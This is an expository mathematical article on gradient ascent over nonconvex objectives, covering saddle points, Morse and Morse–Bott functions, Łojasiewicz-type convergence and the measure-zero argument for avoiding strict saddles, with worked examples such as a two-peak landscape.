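# Saddle points and convergence of gradient methods on nonconvex objectives with nondegenerate maxima

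## Critical points, curvature and gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is an iterative method for finding high values of a function of many variables. From a starting point, it repeatedly takes a short step in the direction in which the function rises fastest. Gradient descent reverses the sign of the step to lower the function, and variants of it train modern neural networks. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe such training as the search for weights and biases that minimise an objective, typically the average error on a set of examples. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise cumulative reward, fits gradient ascent more naturally.

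Gradient ascent uses only the local slope. On a concave function, whose graph is a single dome, that is enough, because every point of zero slope is a global maximum. Most objectives in machine learning are not concave. They are called nonconvex because the literature usually deals with minimisation. They can have many peaks of different heights and, between the peaks, saddle points, where the ground is level but higher ground lies nearby, as in the middle of a mountain pass. Gradient ascent can stall there. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) states that saddles significantly outnumber local optima in many applications, and that it is easy to construct starting points from which gradient descent ends at a saddle.

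### The update and its continuous limit

Let J be the objective, a twice continuously differentiable function that assigns a number to every vector θ of n real parameters. Its gradient ∇J(θ) is the vector of its n partial derivatives. For a small displacement v,

J(θ + v) = J(θ) + v·∇J(θ) + terms of order |v|².

Among all displacements of the same small length, the one along ∇J(θ) therefore raises J the most, and gradient ascent repeats the update

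θ ← θ + η∇J(θ),

where η > 0 is the step size, or learning rate. Putting v = η∇J(θ) into the expansion shows that one step changes J by η|∇J(θ)|² plus a term of order η². A small enough step raises J wherever the gradient is not zero, while a large one can overshoot. How small is small enough depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Suppose the gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between the points. Then every step with η ≤ 1/β raises J by at least (η/2)|∇J(θ)|², as Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove in the descending version.

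Shrinking η towards zero while taking proportionally more steps gives gradient flow, the differential equation dθ/dt = ∇J(θ). J never falls along the flow, since the chain rule gives dJ/dt = |∇J(θ)|². Gradient ascent is Euler's method for this equation, which replaces the smooth curve with short straight segments. Under mild smoothness conditions, the gap between the two over a fixed stretch of time shrinks in proportion to η. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) uses this classical result to compare theory for the flow with numerical runs. The two can still have different limits as time goes to infinity, as in one case in the example below.

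### Critical points and the Hessian

A critical point is a point where ∇J is zero, so gradient flow and gradient ascent started there do not move. It is a local maximum if no nearby point has a higher value of J, a local minimum if none has a lower value, and a saddle point otherwise.

Second derivatives usually tell these apart. The Hessian of J is the n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²J/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ. It is symmetric, so it has n real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ with perpendicular eigenvectors. Near a critical point θ*,

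J(θ* + v) ≈ J(θ*) + ½(λ₁v₁² + … + λₙvₙ²),

where vᵢ is the component of v along the i-th eigenvector. The eigenvalues are the curvatures of J. Along an eigenvector with positive curvature J rises quadratically in both directions, and along one with negative curvature it falls. If all curvatures are negative the point is a strict local maximum, if all are positive it is a strict local minimum, and if both signs occur it is a saddle.

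A critical point with zero curvature can be a maximum, a minimum or neither. At x = 0, the functions −x⁴, x⁴ and x³ all have zero slope and zero curvature, but the first has a maximum, the second a minimum and the third neither. Much of the theory therefore depends on whether a critical point is nondegenerate, meaning that its Hessian has no zero eigenvalue, or degenerate, meaning that it has at least one. Even simple functions can have degenerate critical points. For example, J(x, y) = −x² has a ridge of maxima along x = 0, and each is degenerate because moving along the ridge does not change J. A smooth function with only nondegenerate critical points is called a Morse function, and the next section covers the consequences of this property.

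A saddle is strict if at least one curvature is positive, so that J rises quadratically in some direction. At a non-strict saddle no curvature is positive, and J can increase only through third- or higher-order terms. Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2025) point out in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* that such a saddle is always degenerate. If none of its curvatures were zero, all would be negative, and the point would be a maximum. A degenerate saddle can still be strict. For example, x² − y², as a function of three variables x, y and z, has a strict saddle at the origin that is degenerate because the function does not depend on z.

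Non-strict saddles can trap a gradient method in a way that strict ones cannot. Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, illustrate this with descent on x³, which is ascent on J(x) = −x³. The update is x ← x − 3ηx². From every start between 0 and 1/(3η), the iterates decrease towards 0 and never pass it, although 0 is not a maximum because J is higher at every negative x.

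Definitions of "saddle" vary. Bandeira and colleagues use the word only for critical points whose Hessian has eigenvalues of both signs, which excludes the point x = 0 of −x³ and every other non-strict saddle. Below, we follow Achour and colleagues in using it for any critical point that is neither a maximum nor a minimum.

### Signs

Most theorems about saddles come from work that minimises a loss L. From here on, we maximise J = −L and restate results about a loss in terms of J. Maximising a function is the same as minimising its negative, as Weissmann (2026) notes in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* before adopting minimisation. With the same starting point and step sizes, gradient ascent on J and gradient descent on L visit exactly the same points, and only the signs of the gradient and the Hessian flip.

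| | Maximising J | Minimising L = −J |
|---|---|---|
| Update | θ ← θ + η∇J(θ) | θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) |
| Target | local maximum of J | local minimum of L |
| Nondegenerate target | all Hessian eigenvalues negative | all Hessian eigenvalues positive |
| Strict saddle | critical point with a positive eigenvalue | critical point with a negative eigenvalue |
| Also a strict saddle by this definition | local minimum of J with a positive eigenvalue | local maximum of L with a negative eigenvalue |

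The last row shows an oddity of the definition. Lee and colleagues require only that at least one eigenvalue have the right sign, and they confirm in a footnote to their 2017 paper that their strict saddles include local maximisers of the loss. In the present convention, a local minimum of J can therefore count as a strict saddle. Musat and Boumal consider this acceptable because one typically doesn't expect or want the method to converge to such a point either. They specify that the definition includes *some* local maxima of the loss. For example, the minimum of J(x) = x⁴ at x = 0 has zero curvature, so it falls outside the definition.

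### A landscape with two peaks

Consider

J(x, y) = −(x² − 1)²/4 − y²/2.

This is the example Lee and colleagues use to build intuition, up to a swap of the axes, a change of sign and an added constant. Its gradient, (x − x³, −y), vanishes only at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The Hessian is diagonal, with entries 1 − 3x² and −1. At (1, 0) and (−1, 0) the curvatures are −2 and −1, so both points are nondegenerate maxima, with J = 0. At the origin the curvatures are +1 and −1, so it is a nondegenerate strict saddle, a pass between the two maxima with J = −1/4.

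Under gradient flow the two coordinates evolve separately. The second obeys dy/dt = −y, so y(t) = y₀e^(−t) and every trajectory approaches the line y = 0. The first obeys dx/dt = x(1 − x²), which has the solution

x(t)² = x₀² / (x₀² + (1 − x₀²)e^(−2t)),

with x keeping its original sign. If x₀ is positive, x(t) tends to 1 and the trajectory ends at the right-hand peak. If x₀ is negative it ends at the left-hand one. If x₀ is exactly zero the gradient has no component along x, and the trajectory moves along the line x = 0 until it comes to rest at the saddle.

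The stable set of a critical point is the set of starting points from which a method converges to it. If the point is a maximum, this set is called its basin. Here the basins are the two open half-planes, and the stable set of the saddle is the line between them. Achour and colleagues state the general rule that, under gradient flow, the stable set of a nondegenerate critical point is a smooth disk whose dimension equals the number of negative curvatures of J at that point. Each peak has two, so its basin is a two-dimensional region of the plane. The saddle has one, so its stable set is a curve. A nondegenerate minimum has none, so the flow converges to it only if it starts there.

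A line in the plane has measure zero, meaning that boxes of arbitrarily small total area can cover it. For any ε > 0, a box of width ε/2 can cover the first unit of the line's length, a box of width ε/4 the next, and so on, for a total area of ε. A starting point drawn from any continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution or a uniform one over a square, lands on the line with probability zero. The same holds in higher dimensions for any smooth surface of lower dimension than the space around it.

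Convergence to the saddle has probability zero only when the start is random, and even then it is not impossible. Bandeira and colleagues list the zero vector, along with random initialisation, as a typical initial guess. In this landscape the zero vector is the saddle, where the gradient is zero, so the method never moves. A start near the line also takes time to escape. From (0.01, 1) with η = 0.1, gradient ascent needs a little over forty steps before x reaches 0.5.

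Discrete steps complicate the picture slightly. Gradient ascent on J is the pair of updates

x ← x(1 + η − ηx²), y ← (1 − η)y,

and the first of these can jump onto the line x = 0 from outside it, namely when x² = 1 + 1/η. With η = 0.1 that happens at x ≈ ±3.32. Farther out lie lines from which one step leads to x ≈ ±3.32, then lines that lead to those, and so on, crowding towards x ≈ ±4.58. Beyond that distance the iterates overshoot by more at each step and diverge. A start at x = 4 jumps to x = −2 and climbs the left-hand peak, whereas the flow from the same point climbs the right-hand one. Lee and colleagues give the single line as the saddle's whole stable set, which is exact for the flow. For ascent with this step size the stable set is a countable family of parallel lines. Its area is still zero, because countably many sets of area zero have total area zero.

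Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, treat the same function more carefully. In the axes used here, they restrict the starting point to |x| < 2 and |y| < 1 and take η = 1/12. The iterates then stay in this region, and they converge to the saddle exactly when they start on the line x = 0.

### Avoiding saddles and reaching maxima

In the flow version of this example, avoiding the saddle is equivalent to reaching a peak, but this is not true in general. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) prove only avoidance. With a sufficiently small fixed step and a random start, the probability of converging to a given strict saddle is zero. They remark that the theorem is trivially true when the iterates have no limit. This includes sequences that run off to infinity. In the two-peak landscape with η = 0.1, for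 example, a start at x = 5 goes to −7, then to 26.6, and never returns.

Even with a small step size, avoiding strict saddles does not guarantee convergence to a local maximum. Panageas and Piliouras give a function of three variables whose critical points form a line of strict saddles. Almost every trajectory misses this line, and J grows without bound along the trajectory because the function has no maximum. To conclude that a random start leads to a local maximum with probability one, both 2016 papers also assume that the limit exists.

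Without such an assumption, Bandeira and colleagues show that if J is bounded above and η ≤ 1/β, the values of J converge, the gradient tends to zero along the iterates, and every limit point of the iterates is critical. The theorem does not guarantee that a limit point exists, that it is unique, or that it is a maximum.

Close to a critical point, one step of gradient ascent with step size η multiplies the displacement along a Hessian eigenvector with curvature λ by roughly 1 + ηλ. If λ is positive, the displacement grows. At the origin of the example, with η = 0.1, it grows by a tenth per step. This growth makes strict saddles unstable, and it is the basis of the general theorem that, for almost every starting point, gradient ascent does not converge to a strict saddle.

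At a nondegenerate maximum every λ is negative, so if η is less than 2 divided by the largest |λ|, every factor lies strictly between −1 and 1. Nearby iterates then converge to the maximum at a geometric rate. At (1, 0) with η = 0.1 the factors are 0.8 and 0.9, and a hundred steps shrink a small displacement to less than a thirty-thousandth of its size. Convergence to the degenerate maximum of −x⁴ is slower than geometric. With the same step size and a start at x = 1, the iterate is still about 0.11 from the maximum after a hundred steps.

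## What the Morse assumption guarantees

Convergence to the maximum of −x⁴ is slow because the curvature there is zero. A Morse function cannot have such a maximum because all its critical points are nondegenerate. The two-peak landscape is a Morse function, but −x⁴ and the ridge −x² are not.

A Morse function has no non-strict saddles, because non-strict saddles are always degenerate. For gradient ascent, each critical point of a Morse function is therefore either a strict local maximum or a strict saddle, in the wide sense that includes minima.

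### Quadratic coordinates and isolated critical points

Near any critical point J is approximately quadratic. Near a nondegenerate one it is exactly quadratic in suitable coordinates. Bottman, Cooper and Lerario (2023), in *How Regularization Affects the Geometry of Loss Functions*, take this result, the Morse lemma, from John Milnor's textbook. Around a nondegenerate critical point θ* with k positive curvatures there are smooth coordinates u₁, …, uₙ, all zero at θ*, in which

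J = J(θ*) + u₁² + … + u_k² − u_{k+1}² − … − uₙ².

Around the saddle of the two-peak landscape, the coordinates u = (x/2)√(2 − x²) and w = y/√2 make J exactly quadratic, with J = −1/4 + u² − w² on the whole strip |x| < 1.

The Morse lemma describes the values of J, not the paths of gradient ascent. Its nonlinear change of coordinates changes which direction is steepest, so ascent paths on J do not become ascent paths on the quadratic. Near a nondegenerate maximum, a theorem of Philip Hartman does describe the paths. *On gradient flows initialized near maxima* (Belabbas, 2021) applies it to Morse functions, where a once-differentiable change of coordinates turns the gradient flow into the linear system dzᵢ/dt = λᵢzᵢ. The λᵢ are the curvatures of J at the maximum.

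Nondegenerate critical points are also isolated. The gradient ∇J maps n-dimensional space to itself, and its derivative at θ* is the Hessian. If the Hessian is invertible, then ∇J is one-to-one on some ball around θ* by the inverse function theorem. Since ∇J(θ*) = 0, no other point in that ball has zero gradient.

Because the critical points of a Morse function are isolated, a compact (closed and bounded) set contains only finitely many of them. Infinitely many would accumulate at some point of the set, and by continuity the gradient would vanish there, making that point a critical point that is not isolated. On an unbounded domain, a Morse function can have infinitely many critical points, as sin x does on the real line. An isolated critical point can still be degenerate, as the maximum of −x⁴ is.

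Belabbas uses this finiteness to describe where gradient flow converges. Restated for ascent, the result applies to a Morse function on a compact region where the gradient points inward along the boundary, so no trajectory can leave. Every trajectory converges to one of the finitely many critical points, and the region splits into their stable sets. Only the maxima have stable sets of full dimension, so almost every starting point leads to a maximum.

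His main theorem concerns starts near a minimum of J. For a typical Morse function, each minimum has two associated maxima, which may coincide, and a random start close enough to the minimum reaches one of them with probability as near to 1 as desired. This happens because displacements from the minimum grow fastest along the direction of largest curvature, so nearly all trajectories leave close to that line, on one side or the other.

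### Convergence to a single point

For discrete steps, if J is bounded above and η is at most 1/β, the gradient tends to zero and every limit point of the iterates is critical. This does not imply that the iterates converge, but they do if J is Morse and they stay in a bounded region.

The iterates are bounded, so they have at least one limit point. Every limit point is a critical point, and the region contains only finitely many of these. We can draw a small ball around each, with gaps between the balls. All but finitely many iterates lie inside the balls, because otherwise the ones outside would have a limit point that is not a critical point. The steps η∇J(θ) tend to zero, so eventually every step is shorter than the gaps and the sequence stays in one ball. The radius was arbitrary, so the sequence converges to the centre of that ball.

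The limit points of a bounded sequence with vanishing steps form a connected set, and the only nonempty connected subsets of a discrete set are single points. So if the limit points are all critical points, and the critical points are isolated, the sequence converges to one of them. That point can be a saddle, as in the two-peak landscape, where sequences that start on the line x = 0 converge to the saddle.

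The Morse property does not keep the iterates bounded, because it constrains J only at critical points, and a function may have none. For example, J(x) = −e^(−x) has no critical points, so it is a Morse function, and it is bounded above by zero. Under gradient flow, x grows like log t, so the gradient tends to zero but the trajectory has no limit point.

A common way to keep the iterates bounded is to assume that the set of points at least as high as the start is bounded. Small enough steps never lower J, so the iterates stay in this set. In the two-peak landscape the assumption holds for every start, because J tends to −∞ in all directions, but the step size required depends on the start. From x = 5 the set extends to |x| = 5, where the second derivative in x is −74, so η should be at most about 1/74. The run from x = 5 that diverged used η = 0.1. Patel and Berahas (2024), in *Gradient Descent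 in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients*, object that much of the existing theory assumes either one β for the whole space or bounded iterates, and that objectives from data science satisfy neither assumption.

### Endless circling and the Łojasiewicz inequality

Without the Morse property, bounded trajectories can fail to converge. In 1944 Haskell Curry described a surface with a spiral gully that makes infinitely many turns around a circle, so that steepest descent follows the gully and approaches every point of the circle without settling on any. Absil, Mahony and Andrews (2005), in *Convergence of the Iterates of Descent Methods for Analytic Cost Functions*, study a function of this type, known as the Mexican hat. Mahony, Absil and Andrews (2004) gave its formula in an earlier talk of the same title. With the sign reversed for ascent and in polar coordinates (r,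 φ), it is

J = −e^(−1/(1−r²)) · [1 − A(r) sin(φ − 1/(1−r²))], with A(r) = 4r⁴ / (4r⁴ + (1−r²)⁴),

for r < 1, and J = 0 for r ≥ 1. The landscape is a pit surrounded by a flat plateau. A trajectory of the flow that starts on the spiral φ = 1/(1−r²) stays on it. As r approaches 1 the angle grows without bound. At r = 0.99 it is about 50 radians, or eight turns, and at r = 0.999 it is about eighty turns. J rises to 0 and the gradient tends to zero, but every point of the unit circle is a limit point. All of these points are degenerate, because every derivative of J vanishes on the circle.

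The trajectory circles extremely slowly. Near the rim, dφ/dt is close to e^(−φ), so φ grows like log t, and each new turn takes about 535 times as long as the whole trajectory before it. A computer run would appear to have stopped. Mahony and colleagues note that in practice descent algorithms converge to single points, and counterexamples are "very few and far between".

One reason is that many objectives are analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their own Taylor series. Polynomials, exponentials and their compositions are analytic, whereas the Mexican hat is smooth but not analytic at r = 1. In the 1960s Stanisław Łojasiewicz proved that an analytic function satisfies, near each critical point θ*,

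|∇J(θ)| ≥ c |J(θ) − J(θ*)|^s

for some c > 0 and some exponent s between 0 and 1. The gradient therefore cannot be too small at a point whose height still differs from that of θ*. At a nondegenerate critical point s = 1/2 works, because the gradient grows in proportion to the distance and the height difference at most in proportion to its square. At the maximum of −x⁴/4 the gradient has size |x|³ and the height difference is x⁴/4, so s = 3/4.

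The inequality bounds the length of a trajectory. Let θ* be a limit point of the flow and let g = J(θ*) − J(θ(t)) be the height still to climb. Since dg/dt = −|∇J|²,

d(g^(1−s))/dt = −(1−s) g^(−s) |∇J|² ≤ −(1−s) c |∇J|.

The speed of the flow is |∇J|, so integrating shows that the remaining path is no longer than g^(1−s) / ((1−s)c). Once the trajectory is close enough to θ*, the remaining path is too short to leave the neighbourhood where the inequality holds. A path of finite length has an endpoint, so the trajectory converges to θ*. The proof fails on the Mexican hat because g and |∇J| both behave like e^(−φ) along the spiral, which corresponds to s = 1, just outside the permitted range.

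Łojasiewicz concluded in 1984 that every gradient trajectory of an analytic function either converges to a single point or runs off to infinity. Absil and colleagues extend this to iterates. They require that each step raise J by at least a fixed multiple of |∇J| times the length of the step, and that the method stop moving when J stops rising. Gradient ascent with η ≤ 1/β meets the first requirement with the multiple 1/2, since each step has length η|∇J| and raises J by at least (η/2)|∇J|². Their theorem does not require isolated critical points or an invertible Hessian.

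The same paper contained a proposition that local optima capture nearby iterates, but Absil's erratum withdraws the original version. Quentin Rebjock pointed out that an algorithm could take a long step out of the neighbourhood and land at a better point. The proposition holds if steps shrink to zero near the optimum, as they do in gradient ascent with a fixed η.

*Basin-Preserving Discretizations of Modern Hopfield Retrieval Dynamics* (2026) applies the result from *Convergence of the Iterates* to modern Hopfield networks, a type of associative memory that retrieves a stored pattern by descending an energy function. The energy is analytic and the iterates are bounded, so gradient descent converges to a single critical point for any step size between 0 and 2, and the proof does not require checking any Hessians.

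Analyticity also ensures that a convergent gradient trajectory has a limiting direction, as René Thom conjectured in 1989 and Krzysztof Kurdyka, Tadeusz Mostowski and Adam Parusiński proved about ten years later. Gruen (2024), in *Non-sufficiency of smoothness in the gradient conjecture*, constructs a smooth function with a trajectory of finite length that winds around its limit infinitely many times, following r = 1/t with angle log log t. Starting from r = 1/2, it completes its first turn at r ≈ 10⁻¹⁶¹. At a nondegenerate maximum, Hartman's theorem rules out such spirals even if the function is not analytic, because every trajectory of the linearized system has a limiting direction.

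In *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, Absil and Kurdyka (2006) prove that for analytic functions the stable points of the gradient flow are exactly the local minima for descent, or the local maxima for ascent. For smooth functions, neither stability nor local optimality implies the other. For a Morse function, the equivalence follows from the curvatures alone, because under gradient ascent the maxima attract the flow and every other critical point has a direction in which the flow escapes.

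### The rate near a nondegenerate maximum

Analyticity guarantees convergence, but the rate can be geometric or much slower depending on the exponent s at the limit, and s is usually unknown. Nondegeneracy fixes s at 1/2, and near a maximum the curvatures determine an exact rate.

Let the curvatures at a nondegenerate maximum θ* range from −M to −m, with 0 < m ≤ M. The factors 1 + ηλ by which one step multiplies small displacements then range from 1 − ηM to 1 − ηm. Let ρ be the larger of |1 − ηM| and |1 − ηm|. If η < 2/M, then ρ < 1. Because the Hessian is continuous, for any ρ′ slightly above ρ there is a ball around θ* in which every step multiplies the distance to θ* by at most ρ′. The factor ρ is smallest when the two extremes balance, 1 − ηm = ηM − 1. This gives η = 2/(m + M) and

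ρ = (M − m)/(M + m) = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1),

where κ = M/m is the condition number of the maximum, the ratio of its sharpest to its gentlest curvature.

At the peaks of the two-peak landscape the curvatures are −2 and −1, so κ = 2, the best step size is 2/3 and the convergence factor is 1/3. In a run from (1.1, 0.1) with this step size, the error in y shrinks by a factor of exactly 3 at each step. The error in x approaches this rate, changing sign at each step as its size goes from 0.1 to 0.054, 0.012, 0.0044 and 0.0014. At this rate, thirteen steps reduce the error a millionfold. With κ = 100 the convergence factor is 99/101, and the same reduction takes about 690 steps.

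The rate is also robust to small changes in the objective. In bilevel optimisation, one problem is nested inside another, so the inner objective changes whenever the outer variables do. *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition* (2025) proves that, near a nondegenerate optimum of the inner problem, gradient descent keeps a uniform geometric rate under small changes of the outer variables.

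For the degenerate maximum of J(x) = −x⁴/4, the update is x ← x − ηx³. Expanding shows that each step increases 1/x² by about 2η, so the error after t steps is about 1/√(2ηt). With η = 0.1 and a start at x = 1, the error is about 0.22 after a hundred steps and 0.022 after ten thousand, so each further decimal place takes about a hundred times as many steps.

### Almost every linear tilt gives a Morse function

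Degenerate critical points are exceptional in the following sense. If J is any twice continuously differentiable function, then J(θ) + a·θ is a Morse function for every vector a outside a set of measure zero.

The proof uses Sard's theorem. If F is a continuously differentiable map from n-dimensional space to itself, then the values that F takes at points where its derivative is singular form a set of measure zero. Here F(θ) = −∇J(θ), whose derivative is minus the Hessian of J. A point θ is critical for the tilted function exactly when ∇J(θ) + a = 0, that is, when F(θ) = a. The tilted function has the same Hessian as J because the second derivatives of a linear term are zero. So if a lies outside the measure-zero set, the Hessian is invertible at every critical point of the tilted function.

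For −x⁴/4, the only exceptional tilt is a = 0. With any other a, the only critical point is the cube root of a, where the second derivative is −3a^(2/3). Bottman and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a different perturbation, a quadratic term with a separate coefficient for each parameter, which they use to regularise neural-network losses. They also cite the classical fact that Morse functions can approximate any bounded smooth function uniformly.

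The theorem describes random tilts of an objective, so it does not show that the original objective, the case a = 0, is a Morse function. An objective with a built-in symmetry or redundancy can be an exception by design. A tilt can also remove the maxima of the original. The function J(x, y) = −x² has a whole ridge of global maxima, but adding a₁x + a₂y with a₂ ≠ 0 leaves it with no critical points. The tilted function is Morse only because it has no critical points that could be degenerate, and ascent runs along the former ridge to infinity.

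A maximum that survives tilting may be almost degenerate. Tilting −x⁴/4 by a = 10⁻⁶ gives a curvature of −0.0003 at the maximum, so with η = 0.1, ascent near that point needs more than 30,000 steps to reduce the error by a factor of e. Tilting can also remove a critical point but leave a slow region. The function −x³ has a non-strict saddle at 0, which tilting by −10⁻⁶x removes. The flow must still cross the nearly flat region around 0, which takes about 1,800 units of time, or some 18,000 steps with η = 0.1.

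Quantitative results therefore need a stronger condition. For μ > 0, a μ-Morse function is a Morse function whose Hessian eigenvalues at critical points all have absolute value at least μ. The two-peak landscape is 1-Morse. A Morse function with finitely many critical points is always μ-Morse for some μ, but one with infinitely many may not be. For example, all critical points of sin x/(1 + x²) are nondegenerate, but their curvatures tend to zero as |x| grows. The definition restricts curvature only at critical points. The tilted −x³ has no critical points, so it is μ-Morse for every μ, even though gradient methods move slowly along part of it. Time bounds, such as those for trust-region methods on μ-Morse functions, need further assumptions about the function away from its critical points.

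### When the maxima form a surface

A Morse function has only isolated critical points, so J cannot be Morse if its maxima form a curve or a surface. Such sets are common, and *Sharper Convergence Rates for Nonconvex Optimisation via Reduction Mappings* (2025) attributes them to symmetries and invariances of the problem, since moving θ along a symmetry does not change J.

The gradient is zero everywhere on a surface of critical points, so its derivative in any direction tangent to the surface is also zero. The Hessian therefore has a zero eigenvalue for each independent tangent direction. A Morse–Bott function is one whose critical points form smooth surfaces, which may be single points, and whose Hessian has no other zero eigenvalues there. *Convergence of High-Index Saddle Dynamics for Degenerate Saddle Points on Critical Manifolds* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding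 version of the Morse lemma, which states that in suitable coordinates J is constant along the surface and exactly a sum and difference of squares across it.

For example, the maxima of J(a, b) = −(ab − 1)²/2 form the hyperbola ab = 1. At each maximum, the curvature is zero along the hyperbola and −(a² + b²) perpendicular to it. The only other critical point is the origin, a nondegenerate saddle with curvatures +1 and −1, so J is a Morse–Bott function.

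Gradient flow still converges to a single point here. It conserves a² − b², so a path starting at (2, 0) ends at about (2.06, 0.49) on the hyperbola. More generally, gradient flow converges to a single point when the region where J exceeds its starting value is bounded and J is Morse–Bott along its sets of maxima. Mahony and colleagues list this among the known cases of single-point convergence.

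The geometric rate survives too. Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, compare four conditions used in the literature. Let S be a set of local maxima of equal height J*, and let μ > 0. In terms of J, near a point of S, they are:

| Condition | Statement |
|---|---|
| Morse–Bott | S is a smooth surface, and every curvature across it is at most −μ |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz | J* − J(θ) ≤ \|∇J(θ)\|² / (2μ) |
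| Error bound | μ · (distance from θ to S) ≤ \|∇J(θ)\| |
| Quadratic growth | J* − J(θ) ≥ (μ/2) · (distance from θ to S)² |

Rebjock and Boumal prove that for twice continuously differentiable functions these conditions are equivalent, up to an arbitrarily small loss in μ and a smaller neighbourhood. Surprisingly, the three inequalities force S to be smooth, although they place no explicit condition on its shape. Suppose that S were a cross of two lines, as for J = −x²y². The Hessian would have to vanish at the crossing, because the gradient is zero along both lines. Quadratic growth requires a curvature of at most −μ at every other point of the cross, and a continuous Hessian cannot satisfy both requirements. Ascent on −x²y² does slow down near the crossing, and along the diagonal x = y the error falls like 1/√t, as it does for −x⁴/4.

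A step with η ≤ 1/β raises J by at least (η/2)|∇J|², which by the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality is at least ημ(J* − J). Each step therefore multiplies the gap J* − J by at most 1 − ημ, and the distance to S shrinks geometrically at the rate √(1 − ημ). The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality is the Łojasiewicz inequality with s = 1/2, so the path has finite length and the iterates converge to one point of S.

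With η = 1/β and β/μ = 2, the guaranteed factor is about 0.71, compared with 1/3 for an isolated maximum with κ = 2 at the best step size. Much of the gap comes from the method of proof. The linearised update leaves a displacement along the surface of maxima unchanged, and the factors 1 + ηλ across the surface are the same as for an isolated maximum. On the ridge of −x², for example, each step multiplies x by 1 − 2η and leaves y unchanged. *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition* (2026) sharpens the constants for gradient descent, and *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions* (2026) sharpens them for a variant with momentum.

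Unlike at an isolated maximum, the curvature perpendicular to a surface of maxima can vary from point to point, so the convergence rate depends on where the iterates land. On the hyperbola ab = 1, this curvature is −2 at (1, 1) and about −100 at (10, 0.1). Gradient ascent with step size η = 0.1 is stable near (1, 1) but unstable near (10, 0.1), where stability requires η < 0.02.

Newton's method uses the inverse of the Hessian to choose its steps. Near a nondegenerate maximum its error is roughly squared at each step, but Rebjock and Boumal show that the Morse–Bott property does not guarantee this. Their example, with the sign reversed, is J(x, y) = −(x² + 1)y²/2, whose maxima form the line y = 0. From the point with y = 0.1 and x ≈ 0.574, a single Newton step lands 6.6 away from the line, and starting closer to the line can land even farther away. The Hessian is nearly singular there, so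 its inverse magnifies a small component of the gradient. Rebjock and Boumal prove that adding a cubic penalty on the length of the step restores quadratic convergence to a point on the surface of maxima, even if each step solves its subproblem only approximately.

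## Why almost every starting point avoids strict saddles

Bounded gradient ascent on a Morse function converges to a single critical point, but that point could still be a saddle. If a saddle is strict, only a set of starts of measure zero leads to it, whether or not J is Morse. The proof treats one step of gradient ascent as a map that sends each point to the next,

g(θ) = θ + η∇J(θ).

The map's fixed points are the critical points of J, because the map leaves a point unchanged exactly when the gradient there is zero. Its Jacobian, the matrix of its first derivatives, is I + ηH(θ), where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of J. The Jacobian's eigenvalues are 1 + ηλ, one for each eigenvalue λ of H. At a strict saddle some λ is positive, so the Jacobian has an eigenvalue greater than 1 for every step size η > 0.

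### Close to the saddle

Suppose first that J is quadratic, J = ½(λ₁θ₁² + … + λₙθₙ²). After t steps the i-th coordinate is (1 + ηλᵢ)^t times its starting value. Lee and colleagues compare this with power iteration, which finds the dominant eigenvector of a matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. Any nonzero component along a direction of positive curvature grows at every step. The iterates can converge to the saddle only if all such components start at zero, so the starting point must lie in a subspace with fewer than n dimensions.

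For other functions, a curved surface replaces the subspace, as described by the centre-stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems. Let E be the span of the eigenvectors of I + ηH(θ*) whose eigenvalues have absolute value at most 1. The theorem gives a ball B around θ* and a surface W, tangent to E at θ* and of the same dimension, such that every sequence of iterates that stays in B forever lies in W. At a strict saddle, at least one eigenvalue has absolute value greater than 1, so W has at most n − 1 dimensions and therefore measure zero.

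Split each displacement from θ* into a part s in E and a part u perpendicular to E. If the ball B is small enough, g is almost linear there, and it stretches differences in u by some factor above 1 while hardly stretching differences in s. Take two points in B with the same s and different u. After each step, their difference still lies mostly along u, so the next step stretches it again. The difference grows geometrically while both sequences stay in B, so at least one must eventually leave. For each s, then, at most one u gives a sequence that never leaves B, so the set of such starting points has measure zero.

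For example, J(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 + xy² has a saddle at the origin with curvatures +1 and −1. Without the cubic term, the starting points that converge to the saddle would form the y-axis. With the cubic term and step size η = 0.1, the starting points near the origin that converge to the saddle lie on a curve x ≈ −0.345y², which is tangent to the y-axis at the saddle and bends away from the axis on either side.

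W may also contain starting points from which the iterates do not converge to θ*. For x² − y² as a function of x, y and z, the surface W at the origin is the plane x = 0, and iterates starting at (0, 1, 5) converge to (0, 0, 5). The proof needs only that every sequence converging to θ* eventually lies in W.

### From one neighbourhood to the whole space

Suppose ascent from θ₀ converges to the strict saddle θ*. From some step T on, the iterates stay in B, so the T-th iterate lies in W. The start θ₀ therefore belongs to g^(−T)(W), the set of points that T steps carry into W. Since T depends on the start, the stable set lies in the union of these sets over T = 0, 1, 2, …. In the two-peak landscape with η = 0.1, W is a piece of the line x = 0, and its preimages under more and more steps add the parallel lines at x ≈ ±3.32 and others farther out.

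The argument above covers one saddle. It extends to countably many saddles because a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero. Isolated saddles are always countable, and Lee and colleagues assumed in 2016 that the saddles were countable. But saddles can fill a line or a surface, and an uncountable union of sets of measure zero can have positive measure.

Panageas and Piliouras removed the assumption with Lindelöf's lemma. By this lemma, any family of open sets in n-dimensional space has a countable subfamily with the same union. Each strict saddle has its own ball, so countably many of these balls, B₁, B₂, …, cover all the strict saddles. A sequence that converges to a strict saddle eventually stays in some Bᵢ, and from then on it lies in the surface Wᵢ, even if its limit is not the centre of Bᵢ. All the starting points that lead to strict saddles therefore lie in the countable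 union of the sets g^(−T)(Wᵢ) over all i and T.

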